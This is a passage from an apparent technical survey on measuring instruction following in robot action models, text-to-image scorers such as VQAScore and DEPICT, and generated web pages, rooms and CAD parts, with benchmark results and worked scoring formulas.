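Testers can also check whether the robot does the new task. Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF for this purpose, with 50 new tasks in LIBERO scenes. Some ask for objects that were only background in training, some for a different object or a longer sequence of steps, and some for objects that the LIBERO training data doesn't contain. The researchers ran each task 50 times and recorded whether the robot followed the new instruction or went back to the task it had learned for that scene, which they call "biased" behaviour:

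| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the requested task | Touched the old task's object | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

The two touching rates can add up to more than 100%, because the gripper may touch both objects in one run.

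Without the last two columns, the low success rates could simply mean that the new tasks were too hard. The biased rates show that the robots were usually doing something quite competently, but not what they were instructed to do. They also suggest that the test with no instruction overstated how much π0 relied on instructions. π0 completed only 18.5% of the LIBERO tasks without an instruction, yet it completed the old task in 45.0% of runs when instructed to do something else. The two tests use different sets of tasks, but the empty instruction probably disrupted π0 and hid some of its default behaviour.

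Fang and colleagues then removed the old task's object from the scenes in one of their suites and kept the new instructions. On average across OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, the share of runs in which the robot touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the success rate rose from 20.0% to 40.0%. So the robots had more of the necessary skill than the first result suggested, and the familiar object had been diverting them from the requested one. Part of the gain could also come from having one fewer object to grasp by mistake.

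The same fault appeared on a real arm. The researchers trained π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle one of three identical cups, and one demonstration each for the left and right cups. The arm still went to the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when asked for the left one, and in 7 of 10 when asked for the right. In another scene, the arm had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. When asked for only the apple, it often added the banana too. Shortening a familiar instruction is therefore a useful swap, because it tests whether the robot stops when it should. As a remedy, Fang and colleagues propose counterfactual action guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the movements predicted with and without the instruction.

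### Rewording the instruction

A rewording test instead checks whether behaviour stays the same when only the wording changes. It can't show on its own that a system follows instructions, because a robot that ignores language would also pass. For example, Li and colleagues found that rewording clearly reduced the success of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 only in the Goal suite, by 10.4 and 7.2 points respectively. That is the only suite where all of their success depends on the instruction.

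OpenVLA, which uses the instruction everywhere, was much more sensitive to rewording. Its success on the Spatial tasks fell from 85.6% to 47.6% when the instructions were reworded. It had been trained on one sentence per task, and the standard test repeats that sentence character for character. Replacing words with synonyms lowered success by 14.8 points, adding typing errors and odd capitals by 28.8, and restructuring the sentence by 48.0. One restructured instruction begins "between the plate and the ramekin there is a black bowl" and ends with a clause giving the plate as the bowl's new place.

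Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,092 rewordings of the Goal instructions for *LIBERO-Para* and tested seven model configurations on them. Success fell by 22.8 to 51.9 points. The most damaging change was renaming the object, such as calling the stove a "cooktop". In 80% to 96% of the failures, the arm's path departed from the correct one, which suggests that the model was attempting the wrong task rather than carrying out the right one badly.

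OpenVLA-OFT lost 33.2 points in this test but only 10.4 in Li and colleagues' test on the same suite, probably because they instructed their rewording model to preserve every object reference. The measured drop in score from rewording therefore depends heavily on which words the testers allow to change.

Kim and colleagues also give more credit for success on harder rewordings. They measure how far a rewording is from the original as:

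distance = 1 − (keyword similarity + structural similarity) / 2

Keyword similarity compares the meanings of the main words in the original and reworded instructions, and structural similarity compares the grammar of the two instructions. Weighting each success by the distance calculated from these similarities lowered VLA-Adapter's score from 46.3% to 36.1%, so its successes were mostly on the easier rewordings. The score for π0.5 fell less, from 71.4% to 65.4%.

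A rewording must keep the original meaning. Li and colleagues had a language model check theirs, but one of the researchers read 240 of them and judged that 78 had changed the task. This didn't overturn the result, because the measured losses stayed within their original margins of error when the team counted only the other 162. Still, testers should read the reworded instructions before attributing a failure to the robot.

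Li and colleagues also show why it helps to test with both reworded and wrong instructions. After they trained OpenVLA on varied wordings, rewording no longer reduced its success on the Spatial tasks. Rewording wouldn't affect a model that ignored its instructions either. But when given a wrong instruction, OpenVLA completed the original task only 2.8% of the time, so it was still using the words.

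### Irrelevant remarks and translations

In *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026) asked crowdworkers to reword robot commands. Success rates usually fell by around 20%. For LLARP, a model that moves around a simulated home, the rate fell from 98.3% to 83.7% with the workers' wording, but only to 97.4% with a language model's. Testing with machine-written commands can therefore make a robot look more robust than it would be with real users.

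The researchers also added irrelevant remarks before or after the command. A few random words reduced LLARP's success to 90.8%, while remarks about where another object was, which resemble its usual commands, reduced it to 46.2%. In one run, the robot was told to find a lid and move it to a black table, with an added remark about an apple on the sofa. It went to the sofa, then wandered around picking up unrelated things. The length of the remark also mattered, with random remarks of seven to ten words cutting OpenVLA's success on the Goal suite from 77.5% to 18.9%.

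Sensitivity to added text doesn't prove that a robot understands the instruction. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added distracting text to the instructions for seven models. Five kept roughly 60% to 73% of their normal success, but OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA fell almost to zero even with the mildest distraction. OpenVLA-OFT does well on most LIBERO tasks with no instruction at all, so text it doesn't need can evidently still stop it from working.

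Translation shows the same thing. For *When Does Language Matter?*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2026) translated the LIBERO instructions into nine languages, including Chinese, Arabic and French. OpenVLA-OFT's average success fell from 97.1% to between 50.8% and 65.3%. Fang and colleagues' results without instructions help to interpret this:

| Suite | English | No instruction | Nine translations |
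|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6% | 83.2% | 49.2–64.0% |
| Object | 98.4% | 98.2% | 73.2–97.8% |
| Goal | 97.9% | 10.0% | 6.4–15.2% |
| Long | 94.5% | 85.0% | 65.0–84.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT scores 97.8% on the Object suite with Spanish instructions, but this is not evidence that it understands Spanish, because it scores 98.2% there with no instruction. In the Goal suite, where it needs the instruction, its success rate in Spanish was 11.2%. On the Spatial tasks, every translation did worse than no instruction. For π0.5, the translations were clearly better than no instruction only in the Object suite, with 67.8% to 80.8% against 56.6%.

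Of 100 failed runs that Dong and colleagues examined, 53 first went wrong while the arm was moving towards its target and another 18 during grasping. This fits the finding from LIBERO-Para that unfamiliar wording mainly affects which task the robot attempts.

### Unusual combinations and negations in pictures

An image generator's defaults come from what usually appears together in its training pictures. Most pictures of bananas show yellow ones, so "a yellow banana" is a weak test of whether the generator uses the word "yellow". "A blue banana" is the equivalent of a counterfactual instruction, because the picture will almost certainly be wrong if the colour word has no effect. For the same reason, a mouse larger than an elephant is a better test than a mouse smaller than one.

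A tester can measure the default by removing one requirement from the prompt. The tester generates one batch of pictures for "a yellow banana" and another for "a banana", starting from the same random noise, and counts the yellow bananas in each. Suppose 98% are yellow with the word and 95% without it. By Li and colleagues' formula, the language share is about 3%. If "a blue banana" produces a blue one 60% of the time and "a banana" never does, the share is 100%. The blue prompt is far more informative about instruction following, even though its success rate is lower.

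Negations work in a similar way when they exclude something the generator would normally include. Many pictures of snowmen have a carrot for a nose, so "a snowman without a carrot nose" requires the generator to depart from its default. "A snowman without a bicycle" is a much weaker test, since nearly any picture of a snowman would pass. It can still reveal a fault where merely mentioning a bicycle makes one appear. The tester can detect this by comparing the pictures with those for "a snowman", provided the scorer handles negated prompts correctly.

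### Whether anyone would ask for this

One objection is that such tests reward systems for doing things few people want, such as drawing a blue banana. A generator that draws ordinary things well may serve its users better than one that excels at strange combinations.

The objection is weak for robots, because asking for the left cup instead of the middle one is unusual only relative to the training data. Fang and colleagues reply that developers can't anticipate every task, since new objects and goals appear after a robot goes into use, and that people choose these general models because they should cope with such changes. The crowdworkers' commands were also in ordinary language, yet they made the robots succeed less often.

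Coding agents are often given rules that oppose their default behavior, since people have little reason to write down a rule that every agent already follows. However, the 44% share in Harness-IF doesn't show how common such rules are, because the researchers added rules to fill gaps in their categories and chose the final 60 jobs partly for how well they separated the models.

The objection is stronger for images, where many requests do match the default. Suppose 90% of users' prompts match it, and a generator satisfies 98% of those but only 40% of the rest. Its overall success rate is 92.2%, which is a fair estimate of how often users get what they asked for. The 40% is a better estimate of how well it follows an instruction when the words make a difference. A benchmark can report both figures, as Harness-IF does with its two accuracies. It can also choose contrary prompts that someone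 might plausibly write, such as a request for a snowman without a carrot nose rather than a mouse larger than an elephant.

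## Scoring an image against its prompt

A prompt such as "a snowman without a carrot nose" is a useful test only if the scorer can distinguish a correct picture from a wrong one. Several well-known scorers tend to give a higher score to the snowman with the carrot. Researchers have developed automatic image scorers in stages since 2021, each correcting a fault in an earlier one. The methods from before 2025 are now mostly of historical interest, but they explain why the current ones work as they do.

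### Comparing two lists of numbers

CLIP, the text encoder in many image generators, also has a network for images. Each network outputs a list of numbers. Training on 400 million captioned images from the web made the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together and dissimilar when they don't. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, used this similarity to judge captions, and other researchers later applied it to generated images:

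CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine similarity of the two lists, 0)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In practice, values ran from about 0 to 0.4, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches them to roughly 0 to 1.

CLIPScore is good at detecting which things a picture contains. When Hessel and colleagues gave it a true caption and a copy with one noun changed, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", it scored the true caption higher 87.2% of the time. It inherits CLIP's weakness at matching attributes to objects, and it also struggles with how objects are arranged. Lin (2024), in *VQAScore*, notes that CLIP can confuse "the moon is over the cow" with "the cow is over the moon", and attributes this to CLIP being trained only to pick the right caption from a small set of unrelated ones. Recognising the main objects is usually enough for that,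 so CLIP gains little from learning word order, much as a robot model gains little from the instruction when the scene already shows which task to do.

CLIPScore also lacks a fixed scale. Cho and colleagues note that 0.3 is a low score for a realistic image and a high one for pixel art, so no single pass mark works for both.

### Finding the objects and measuring their positions

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, checked the objects one by one. Their 553 prompts come from templates such as "a photo of a red bicycle". An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises and gives a confidence for it, and simple rules do the rest:

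| Requirement | Rule |
|---|---|
| Object | The detector finds it with a confidence above 0.3 |
| Count | The number of detections above 0.9 equals the number requested |
| Colour | CLIP picks the requested colour from a list of ten |
| Position | The centres of the two boxes are far enough apart in the requested direction |

A picture passes only if it meets every requirement. Counting needs a higher confidence threshold because the detector tends to report extra objects when several of the same kind are close together. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 increased agreement with people on counts, measured by Cohen's kappa, from 0.37 to 0.65.

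The colour rule works around CLIP's main weakness. The software crops the picture to one object and paints the background grey before using CLIP to identify the colour. CLIP did this reasonably well with only one object in view, and kappa for prompts with two objects of different colours rose from 0.01 to 0.49.

The position rule uses geometry. Object B counts as below object A if:

y of B > y of A + 0.1 × (height of A + height of B)

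Here *y* is the distance from the top of the picture to the centre of the box. When two objects have merged, people don't see one as above the other, so the added margin prevents the rule from assigning them a direction.

Kamath and colleagues point out that this approach is likely to reject a correct picture of a "suitcase under a table", because the two boxes overlap so much. Suppose the table's box is 400 pixels tall, the suitcase's is 300, and their bottom edges are level. The suitcase's centre is then 50 pixels below the table's, but the rule requires 70, so the picture fails. If the suitcase's box were 200 pixels tall, the picture would pass, because the centres would be 100 pixels apart and the rule would require only 60. The suitcase is under the table in both cases, but its height changes the result because the rule compares only two-dimensional boxes.

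The rules can also pass bad pictures. Only the counting prompts have an upper limit on objects, so a picture of three books and two laptops satisfies "a photo of a book and a laptop".

GenEval's verdicts matched human judgments on 83% of images. Two people agreed with each other on 88%, and CLIPScore matched human judgments on 80% when its pass mark was tuned to each type of prompt. The gap between GenEval and CLIPScore was wider on prompts about position, at 82% to 68%. However, GenEval's detector recognizes only 80 kinds of object, and its rules don't cover materials or actions. GenEval's agreement with people has also fallen as image generators have changed.

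### Asking questions about the picture

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, replaced the fixed rules with questions, so they could score almost any prompt. A language model lists the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each. For "three dogs", these are "are there three dogs?" and "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1 to 4. Another language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the software discards those where its answer differs from the expected one. A vision-language model then answers the remaining questions from the picture:

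TIFA score = questions answered as expected / questions asked

The filter worked well. When people checked 1,000 of the remaining questions, they found only seven unreasonable ones. But asking about each element twice creates duplicates. Cho and colleagues judged only 65.4% of TIFA's questions to be unique on a sample of 30 prompts, compared with 97.5% for their own method, Davidsonian Scene Graph. All of its questions expect the answer "yes", so the score is simply:

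Davidsonian Scene Graph score = questions answered "yes" / questions counted

Splitting a prompt can still go wrong. Lin's example is "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", for which Davidsonian Scene Graph asks "Is there another person?" On its own, the question no longer says other than whom. Lin's alternative, VQAScore, leaves the prompt whole and asks one question about it:

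VQAScore = probability of "Yes", given the picture and the question "Does this figure show '[prompt]'? Please answer yes or no."

VQAScore is the probability that a vision-language model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether an image matches its prompt. It distinguishes between images more finely than asking the model for a mark out of 100, since such models tend to give most images a similar mark, such as 90. VQAScore accounts for how the parts of the prompt relate to each other, but a low score doesn't show which part of the image is wrong.

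Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues introduced with the GenEval 2 benchmark, combines separate questions with probabilities. It asks one question per requirement and takes the mean of the probabilities that the vision-language model gives to the expected answers:

Soft-TIFA score = mean of P(expected answer) over all questions

The mean can be arithmetic or geometric. One test picture was supposed to show "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows", a prompt with seven requirements. The model gave a probability of 0.99 to five of the expected answers and less than one in a million to each of the two counts. The arithmetic mean is 0.71, close to the five out of seven requirements that were met. The geometric mean is 0.01, which is the more sensible score for the picture as a whole. It is this low only because the model gave the expected counts such extremely low probabilities.

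### When the right answer is "no"

Many question-list methods count "yes" as the correct answer to every question. This works unless the prompt excludes something. For example, the prompt might be "a man without a hat" and the question "Is the man wearing a hat?" For a correct picture, the vision-language model might give "yes" a probability of 0.03. A fixed-yes rule uses that probability as the score, so the correct picture scores only 0.03.

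Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, have the model answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt without the picture. The score is the probability that the two answers agree:

agreement = P(yes from picture) × P(yes from prompt) + P(no from picture) × P(no from prompt)

Suppose the model reads the prompt and gives "yes" a probability of 0.05. If we treat the remaining 0.95 as the probability of "no", the agreement is 0.03 × 0.05 + 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.92.

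DEPICT then averages the questions, giving more weight to those that the prompt clearly settles:

weight = |P(yes from prompt) − P(no from prompt)|

The hat question has a weight of 0.90. A question that the prompt leaves completely open, with 0.5 for each answer, has a weight of zero. Now add the question "Is there a man?", with a "yes" probability of 0.99 from both picture and prompt, and compare the correct picture with one where the man wears a hat:

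| Picture | Hat question, fixed yes | Hat question, agreement | Both questions, fixed yes | Both questions, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man without a hat | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Man with a hat | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.55 |

The fixed-yes rule ranks the two pictures in the wrong order. This is worse than giving them random scores, because choosing the higher-scoring picture would reliably select the one that breaks the prompt.

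Ramos and colleagues measured the effect on NegBench, which has 5,914 photographs with four captions each, one of them correct. Many of the captions mention something absent, such as "a kitchen with no people". The scorer must give the correct caption the highest score, and guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On the same questions, the fixed-yes rule was right 19.1% of the time and the agreement rule 88.3%. When the correct caption contained only a negation, the fixed-yes rule's accuracy was 2.6%. A larger vision-language model barely helps because the fault is in the formula. With Qwen3.5 models, the fixed-yes rule scored 17.6% at 4 billion parameters and 19.1% at 27 billion.

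VQAScore avoids the problem because its one question contains the whole prompt, including the "without". It was right 84.7% of the time. The full DEPICT score is the average of the agreement score and VQAScore:

DEPICT = 0.5 × weighted agreement + 0.5 × VQAScore

This scored 86.9%, slightly below the agreement rule alone.

The agreement rule depends on the model interpreting the prompt correctly, which it did for 97.6% of the questions about negated captions that Ramos and colleagues could check. A more serious weakness is that the same model answers from both the prompt and the picture. If it treats every snowman as having a carrot nose, it may answer "yes" from a prompt that doesn't mention the nose and from a picture that doesn't show one. The two answers agree, so the error raises the score. Using different models for the picture and the prompt would make this less likely, but would cost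 more.

### How well the scores agree with people

To compare scorers that use different scales, researchers often look only at how they order the pictures. Spearman's rank correlation compares the order that a scorer gives with the order that people give. Without ties, it is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of pictures. It is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. If people rank four pictures 1, 2, 3, 4 and a scorer ranks them 1, 3, 2, 4, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

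When people judge pictures only as correct or incorrect, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct picture scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two correct pictures score 0.9 and 0.6, and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The correct picture scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

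Comparisons between methods are often unfair because each uses a different vision-language model, which researchers call the backbone. Ramos and colleagues ran them all on Qwen3.5-27B. People had rated the pictures in the first three test sets below, so those columns give rank correlations:

| Method | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | RichHF-18K | NegBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidsonian Scene Graph | 0.549 | 0.673 | 0.594 | 34.7% |
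| Soft-TIFA (fixed yes) | 0.546 | 0.762 | 0.636 | 19.1% |
| VQAScore | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.656 | 84.7% |
| Agreement only | 0.671 | 0.763 | 0.612 | 88.3% |
| DEPICT | 0.720 | 0.780 | 0.667 | 86.9% |

DEPICT correlates best with the ratings on all three sets of pictures, but its lead over the best older method is clearly larger than chance would explain only on GenAI-Bench, where the prompts come from graphic designers. For comparison, CLIPScore's published results on the three sets are 0.168, 0.300 and 0.057.

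A better backbone can raise a metric's correlation more than a better scoring method. With its formula unchanged, VQAScore's correlation on GenAI-Bench rose from 0.553 with its original 2024 backbone to 0.628 with Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.698 with Qwen3.5-27B, a total gain of 0.145. Switching from VQAScore to DEPICT on Qwen3.5-27B added only 0.022. But on TIFA160, switching from the original backbone to Qwen3-VL-4B lowered VQAScore's correlation from 0.695 to 0.658. A paper that introduces a new scoring method and a new backbone together therefore needs to test them separately.

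Another approach is to train the scorer on human ratings. In *EvalMuse-40K*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected detailed labels for 40,000 image-prompt pairs and trained a scorer, FGA-BLIP2, that judges individual elements without a list of questions. The strongest trained scorer that Ramos and colleagues included, DynEval-4B, beat DEPICT by 0.802 to 0.691 on TIFA160 when both used Qwen3-VL-4B. DEPICT did better on the other two sets. Switching a trained scorer to a better backbone requires training it again.

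Soft-TIFA did best in Kamath and colleagues' comparison on GenEval 2. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the backbone for every method, TIFA had an AUROC of 91.6%, VQAScore 92.4% and Soft-TIFA 94.5% with the geometric mean. The prompts probably explain much of why these results differ from those in the table above. GenEval 2's prompts come from templates, so the questions can cover every requirement exactly, and none of the prompts contains a negation. Designers' prompts are less regular, and some contain negations.

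Neither rank correlation nor AUROC shows whether the scores are the right size, because halving every score would leave both unchanged. With the geometric mean, Soft-TIFA gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image an average score of 44.6% on GenEval 2, but people judged only 31.0% of the model's pictures fully correct. A developer can use such a score to compare pictures, but should not report it as the share of prompts the generator followed.

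### What GenEval 2 found

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from 3 to 10 requirements. The prompts combine 40 kinds of object with colours, materials, patterns, positions, actions and counts up to seven. One of the longest is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". People checked each requirement separately for half of the benchmark.

The best result in the December 2025 study was the 35.8% full compliance mentioned earlier, which Qwen-Image reached with rewritten prompts. With the original prompts, Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image met every requirement in these shares of pictures:

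| Requirements in the prompt | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 58% |
| 5 | 40% | 42% |
| 7 | 10% | 18% |
| 10 | 2% | 4% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Image met 84.4% of individual requirements overall. If each had the same independent chance of success, the model would have fully met about 60% of the prompts with three requirements and 18% of those with ten. Its actual score was close to that for three requirements but far lower for ten. Either each requirement gets harder to meet as the prompt grows, or the longer prompts contain more of the difficult kinds. The model drew 99% of the requested objects and got 91% of their attributes right, but only about 70% of the counts and positions.

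These figures describe generators released up to 2025, so they don't show the limits of current ones. Scores on the original GenEval are also of little use for judging current generators, because people in the same study already judged about 95% of the leading generators' pictures correct. *RAISE* (2026) reports 0.94 on GenEval's automatic scoring for a method that checks each picture against the prompt's requirements and keeps revising it. That score reflects the repeated checking as well as how well the generator follows a prompt on the first attempt.

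### Prompts of several hundred words

Ten requirements is still a short prompt compared with what some people and rewriting models write. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *TIT-Score*, wrote 200 prompts averaging more than 250 words and generated pictures with 13 models. Fifteen annotators compared pictures made from the same prompt and chose the one that followed it better, which produced 12,832 pairs with a clear winner. The researchers then counted how often each scorer picked the same winner:

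| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 48.5% |
| FGA-BLIP2 | 52.0% |
| VQAScore | 58.2% |
| Describe the picture, then compare texts | up to 66.5% |

Random guessing would get 50%. CLIPScore represents the prompt as a single list of numbers, and CLIP accepts at most 77 tokens, so much of a 250-word prompt may be left out.

Wang and colleagues' own method has a vision-language model describe the picture in detail, then compares the description with the prompt. In the simpler version, a text encoder turns both into lists of numbers:

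TIT-Score = cosine similarity of the prompt and the description

This version reached 66.4%, and one in which a large language model compared the two texts reached 66.5%. The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL 7B chose the same picture as people in only 9.4% of pairs when it marked the pictures directly, but in 63.6% when it wrote descriptions for TIT-Score. A result so far below 50% probably means that it gave both pictures the same mark in most pairs, which fits Lin's remark about marks of 90.

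Even the best version differed from human judgments on a third of the pairs. If the description leaves out a detail in the picture, a correct picture scores lower. The similarity score also doesn't show which requirement is missing. The method is more reliable for comparing generators, because errors on individual pictures partly cancel out. TIT-Score's ranking of the 13 generators had a rank correlation of 0.929 with the human ranking, compared with 0.626 for VQAScore and −0.159 for CLIPScore.

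Wang and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ask about every attribute of a long prompt, but they didn't test TIFA, Davidsonian Scene Graph or an agreement rule on their pictures. DEPICT's question writer has no fixed limit on the number of questions and produced 32 for one caption in RichHF-18K. It is still unclear whether such lists stay complete and accurate for 250-word prompts.

### Choosing between the whole prompt and a question list

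A question list is better when someone needs to know what went wrong. A developer whose generator gets counts wrong learns little from a VQAScore of 0.4, but could see the pattern in separate answers. If any prompt excludes something, the list should use the agreement rule or record the expected answer to each question.

For short prompts that depend on word order, asking one question about the whole prompt works better than asking separate questions. Winoground tests this with pairs of pictures whose captions use the same words in a different order. VQAScore matched both pictures and both captions correctly in 75.5% of cases, compared with 65.8% for the agreement rule, because separate questions can lose the relation that distinguishes the captions.

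VQAScore is also faster, taking about 0.1 seconds per picture in Ramos and colleagues' tests, compared with about 0.5 for DEPICT. The difference shrinks when a developer scores many pictures for one prompt, as when using the scores as training rewards, because DEPICT can reuse the questions and the answers from the prompt.

Averaging VQAScore with the agreement rule is worthwhile when accuracy matters more than speed, because they make different mistakes. On GenAI-Bench, they ordered 19% of picture pairs differently. In those cases, VQAScore was right 53% of the time, the agreement rule 47% and their average 60%. But averaging with a bad rule can lower accuracy. When Ramos and colleagues averaged VQAScore with the fixed-yes score, accuracy on NegBench fell from 84.7% for VQAScore alone to 62.2%.

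The best scorer also depends on the prompts and on how people rated the pictures. In *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected more than 100,000 human ratings in four formats, including marks on a scale, word-by-word checks and side-by-side comparisons. A scorer that did well with one set of prompts or rating format could do worse with another. People gave Stable Diffusion XL the highest average ratings on one set of prompts and Muse the highest on the other. The researchers also distinguish ranking generators, choosing the better of two pictures and scoring a single picture, because the best scorer for one job may not be the best for another. Before adopting a scorer, a developer should have people rate a sample of pictures made from the kind of prompts it will score, and test it on the job it will do.

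## Scoring page layouts, rooms and designed parts

A scorer can ask questions about a screenshot of a web page or a furnished room, but the answers won't show whether the page or room works. When an AI system designs a page, a room or a machine part, it writes code or coordinates that other software turns into something visible. The code can run but produce the wrong layout, or the layout can look right but fail in use. *ScIntBench* (Ying, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated room with a convincing refrigerator that can't open because the system never gave its door a moving joint.

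### The order of checks

The same five checks apply to all three kinds of output:

| Check | Web page | Room | Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run? | The application starts | The scene file loads | The program finishes |
| Does it render? | The page isn't blank | The objects appear | The result is a valid solid |
| Are the elements there? | Buttons, fields, text | Furniture in the right numbers | Holes, slots, legs |
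| Are they in the right place? | Position on the page | Position relative to walls and other objects | Measured positions and sizes |
| Does it work in use? | Clicking and typing have the right effect | Doors open, chairs slide | Pieces fit and move |

The order matters because a page that never starts has no buttons to measure. The scorer must also decide how to count early failures. *Text2CAD-Bench* (2026) warns that a model's good shape scores may cover only the programs that ran. Suppose two systems each write 100 programs. All of the first system's programs run, and 60 are correct. Only 50 of the second system's programs run, and 40 of those are correct. If the scorer discards crashes, the second system leads by 80% to 60%. An overall score should count crashes as failures, which lowers the second system to 40% and leaves the first at 60%.

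### Comparing with a reference design

Many benchmarks store one reference design for each instruction and score how closely the output resembles it. But most instructions allow many designs, so resemblance to one of them is a poor measure of whether the output follows the instruction.

Take the instruction "put a green Save button to the left of a grey Cancel button", on a white page of 1,000 by 800 pixels. Each button measures 100 by 40 pixels, and the lettering is too small to matter. In the reference design, the centre of Save is 300 pixels from the left edge and the centre of Cancel is 450. Three other layouts keep the buttons at the same height:

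| Layout | Centre of Save | Centre of Cancel | Pixels matching the reference | Average displacement | Obeys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel moved right | 300 | 600 | 99.0% | 75 pixels | Yes |
| Buttons swapped | 450 | 300 | 99.0% | 150 pixels | No |
| Both moved right | 450 | 600 | 98.5% | 150 pixels | Yes |

Moving Cancel and swapping the buttons each change 8,000 of the 800,000 pixels, so the two layouts are equally similar to the reference, although only moving Cancel follows the instruction. Moving both buttons also follows it, yet scores lower than the swap. Pairing the buttons by name and measuring how far each has moved only partly solves the problem, because it can't distinguish the swap from moving both.

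A constraint check only tests whether Save's centre is to the left of Cancel's, and it scores all three correctly. It would also pass a page with Save and Cancel in opposite corners, because nobody specified that the two belong together. A reference design contains many such unstated expectations, mixed with arbitrary choices. Constraint checks leave out the arbitrary choices, but their designers have to add the expectations one by one.

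If a designer hands over a mock-up and asks for exactly that page, the reference is the instruction, so a button 150 pixels out of place is an error.

### Web pages and interfaces

*Design2Code* (2024) gave models a screenshot and asked for code to reproduce it. It scored the result by the CLIP similarity of the two screenshots. Because this misses details such as text, it also compared individual elements. *UIBenchKit* (2026) still uses the same element measures, which cover how much of the page's content has a counterpart and how similar the matched blocks are in text, colour and position.

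Neither measure involves using the page. In *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages*, Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had models rebuild 103 pages from real websites, then had an agent repeat a recorded series of clicks, scrolls and typing on each copy. When the models weren't given a list of those actions, the best ones reached visual similarities of 0.71 to 0.79 but success rates of only 0.23 to 0.52.

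Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VISTA*, scored looks and function for each control. They gave 14 coding agents the mock-ups and written requirements for ten web applications and eight Android ones, and asked for working software with a database. Annotators had marked 8,487 interactive components with their position and expected behaviour. The evaluator finds each scored component in the running application, tries it, and gives it a placement score and a behaviour score between 0 and 1:

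joint score = mean of (placement × behaviour) over the components

Multiplying before averaging makes a difference. If one button is in the right place but dead, and another works but is nowhere near its place, average placement and average behaviour are both 0.5, while the joint score is 0. These four agents include the leaders on each platform and the lowest scorer on the web:

| Agent | Web placement | Web behaviour | Web joint | Android joint |
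|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 0.732 | 0.664 | 0.553 | 0.234 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.533 | 0.270 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.756 | 0.505 | 0.460 | 0.378 |
| MAI-Code-1.1 | 0.409 | 0.418 | 0.293 | 0.055 |

On the web, every agent except MAI-Code-1.1 did worse on behaviour than on placement. GPT-6 Astra placed controls best but came seventh on the joint score. Guo and colleagues found at least one unresponsive control in 90.1% of the web applications they audited. This is less bad than it sounds because each web application has about 325 annotated controls. If each control independently had just a 1% chance of failing, 96% of applications would still contain an unresponsive one.

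The placement score had a rank correlation of 0.66 with people's ratings of how faithful 40 applications looked. CLIP similarity had a correlation of 0.04, but on only 20 applications and with a confidence interval from −0.49 to 0.58, so it could still be of some use. Photographs also affect CLIP similarity, and the agents didn't have to reproduce them.

A simple way to test whether a link works is to check whether the page's address changes. On 24 controls, its results matched people's judgments only 50% of the time, because many applications change their content without changing the address, and others change the address but show a fallback page. Checking for the expected change in content raised agreement to 88%.

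Without a mock-up, the scorer has to work from the written request. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote 647 test cases for *WebGen-Bench*, each with an operation for a web-navigation agent to carry out and the expected result. The best off-the-shelf system passed 27.8% in May 2025. By January 2026, *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reported 85.6%, although its system also received a picture of the homepage. *ArtifactsBench* (2025) uses a method that is cheaper to run. Vision-language models check three screenshots, taken during use, against a checklist. They do not score anything that happens between or after the screenshots.

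When an agent clicks through a web page and a test fails, the page may be broken or the agent may have missed a button. *WebCraftBench* (Liu, Zou et al., 2026) reduces this confusion by separating exploration from scoring. An agent first explores the page like a software tester, without seeing the requirements, while the benchmark records which lines of the page's code have run. If three actions in a row reach no new code, a language model reads the unused code and suggests what to try. These suggestions raised the median share of functions reached from 91.9% to 94.3%. After the exploration, a judge compares the recorded evidence with the page's requirements. The benchmark has 5,088 requirements for 369 real requests. A page can reach full coverage and still lack a requested feature, such as a search box, because coverage only measures code that exists. The judge can catch the omission by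 checking the requirements.

Liu and colleagues found a correlation between beauty and usability of 0.85 across models but only 0.36 across individual applications, so a developer can't assume a good-looking page works. People's preferences don't reliably show whether an application works either. The combined score agreed with human choices on 85.3% of 197 pairs, and in the one disagreement with a wide gap in scores, the person had preferred a polished application that crashed on its main function.

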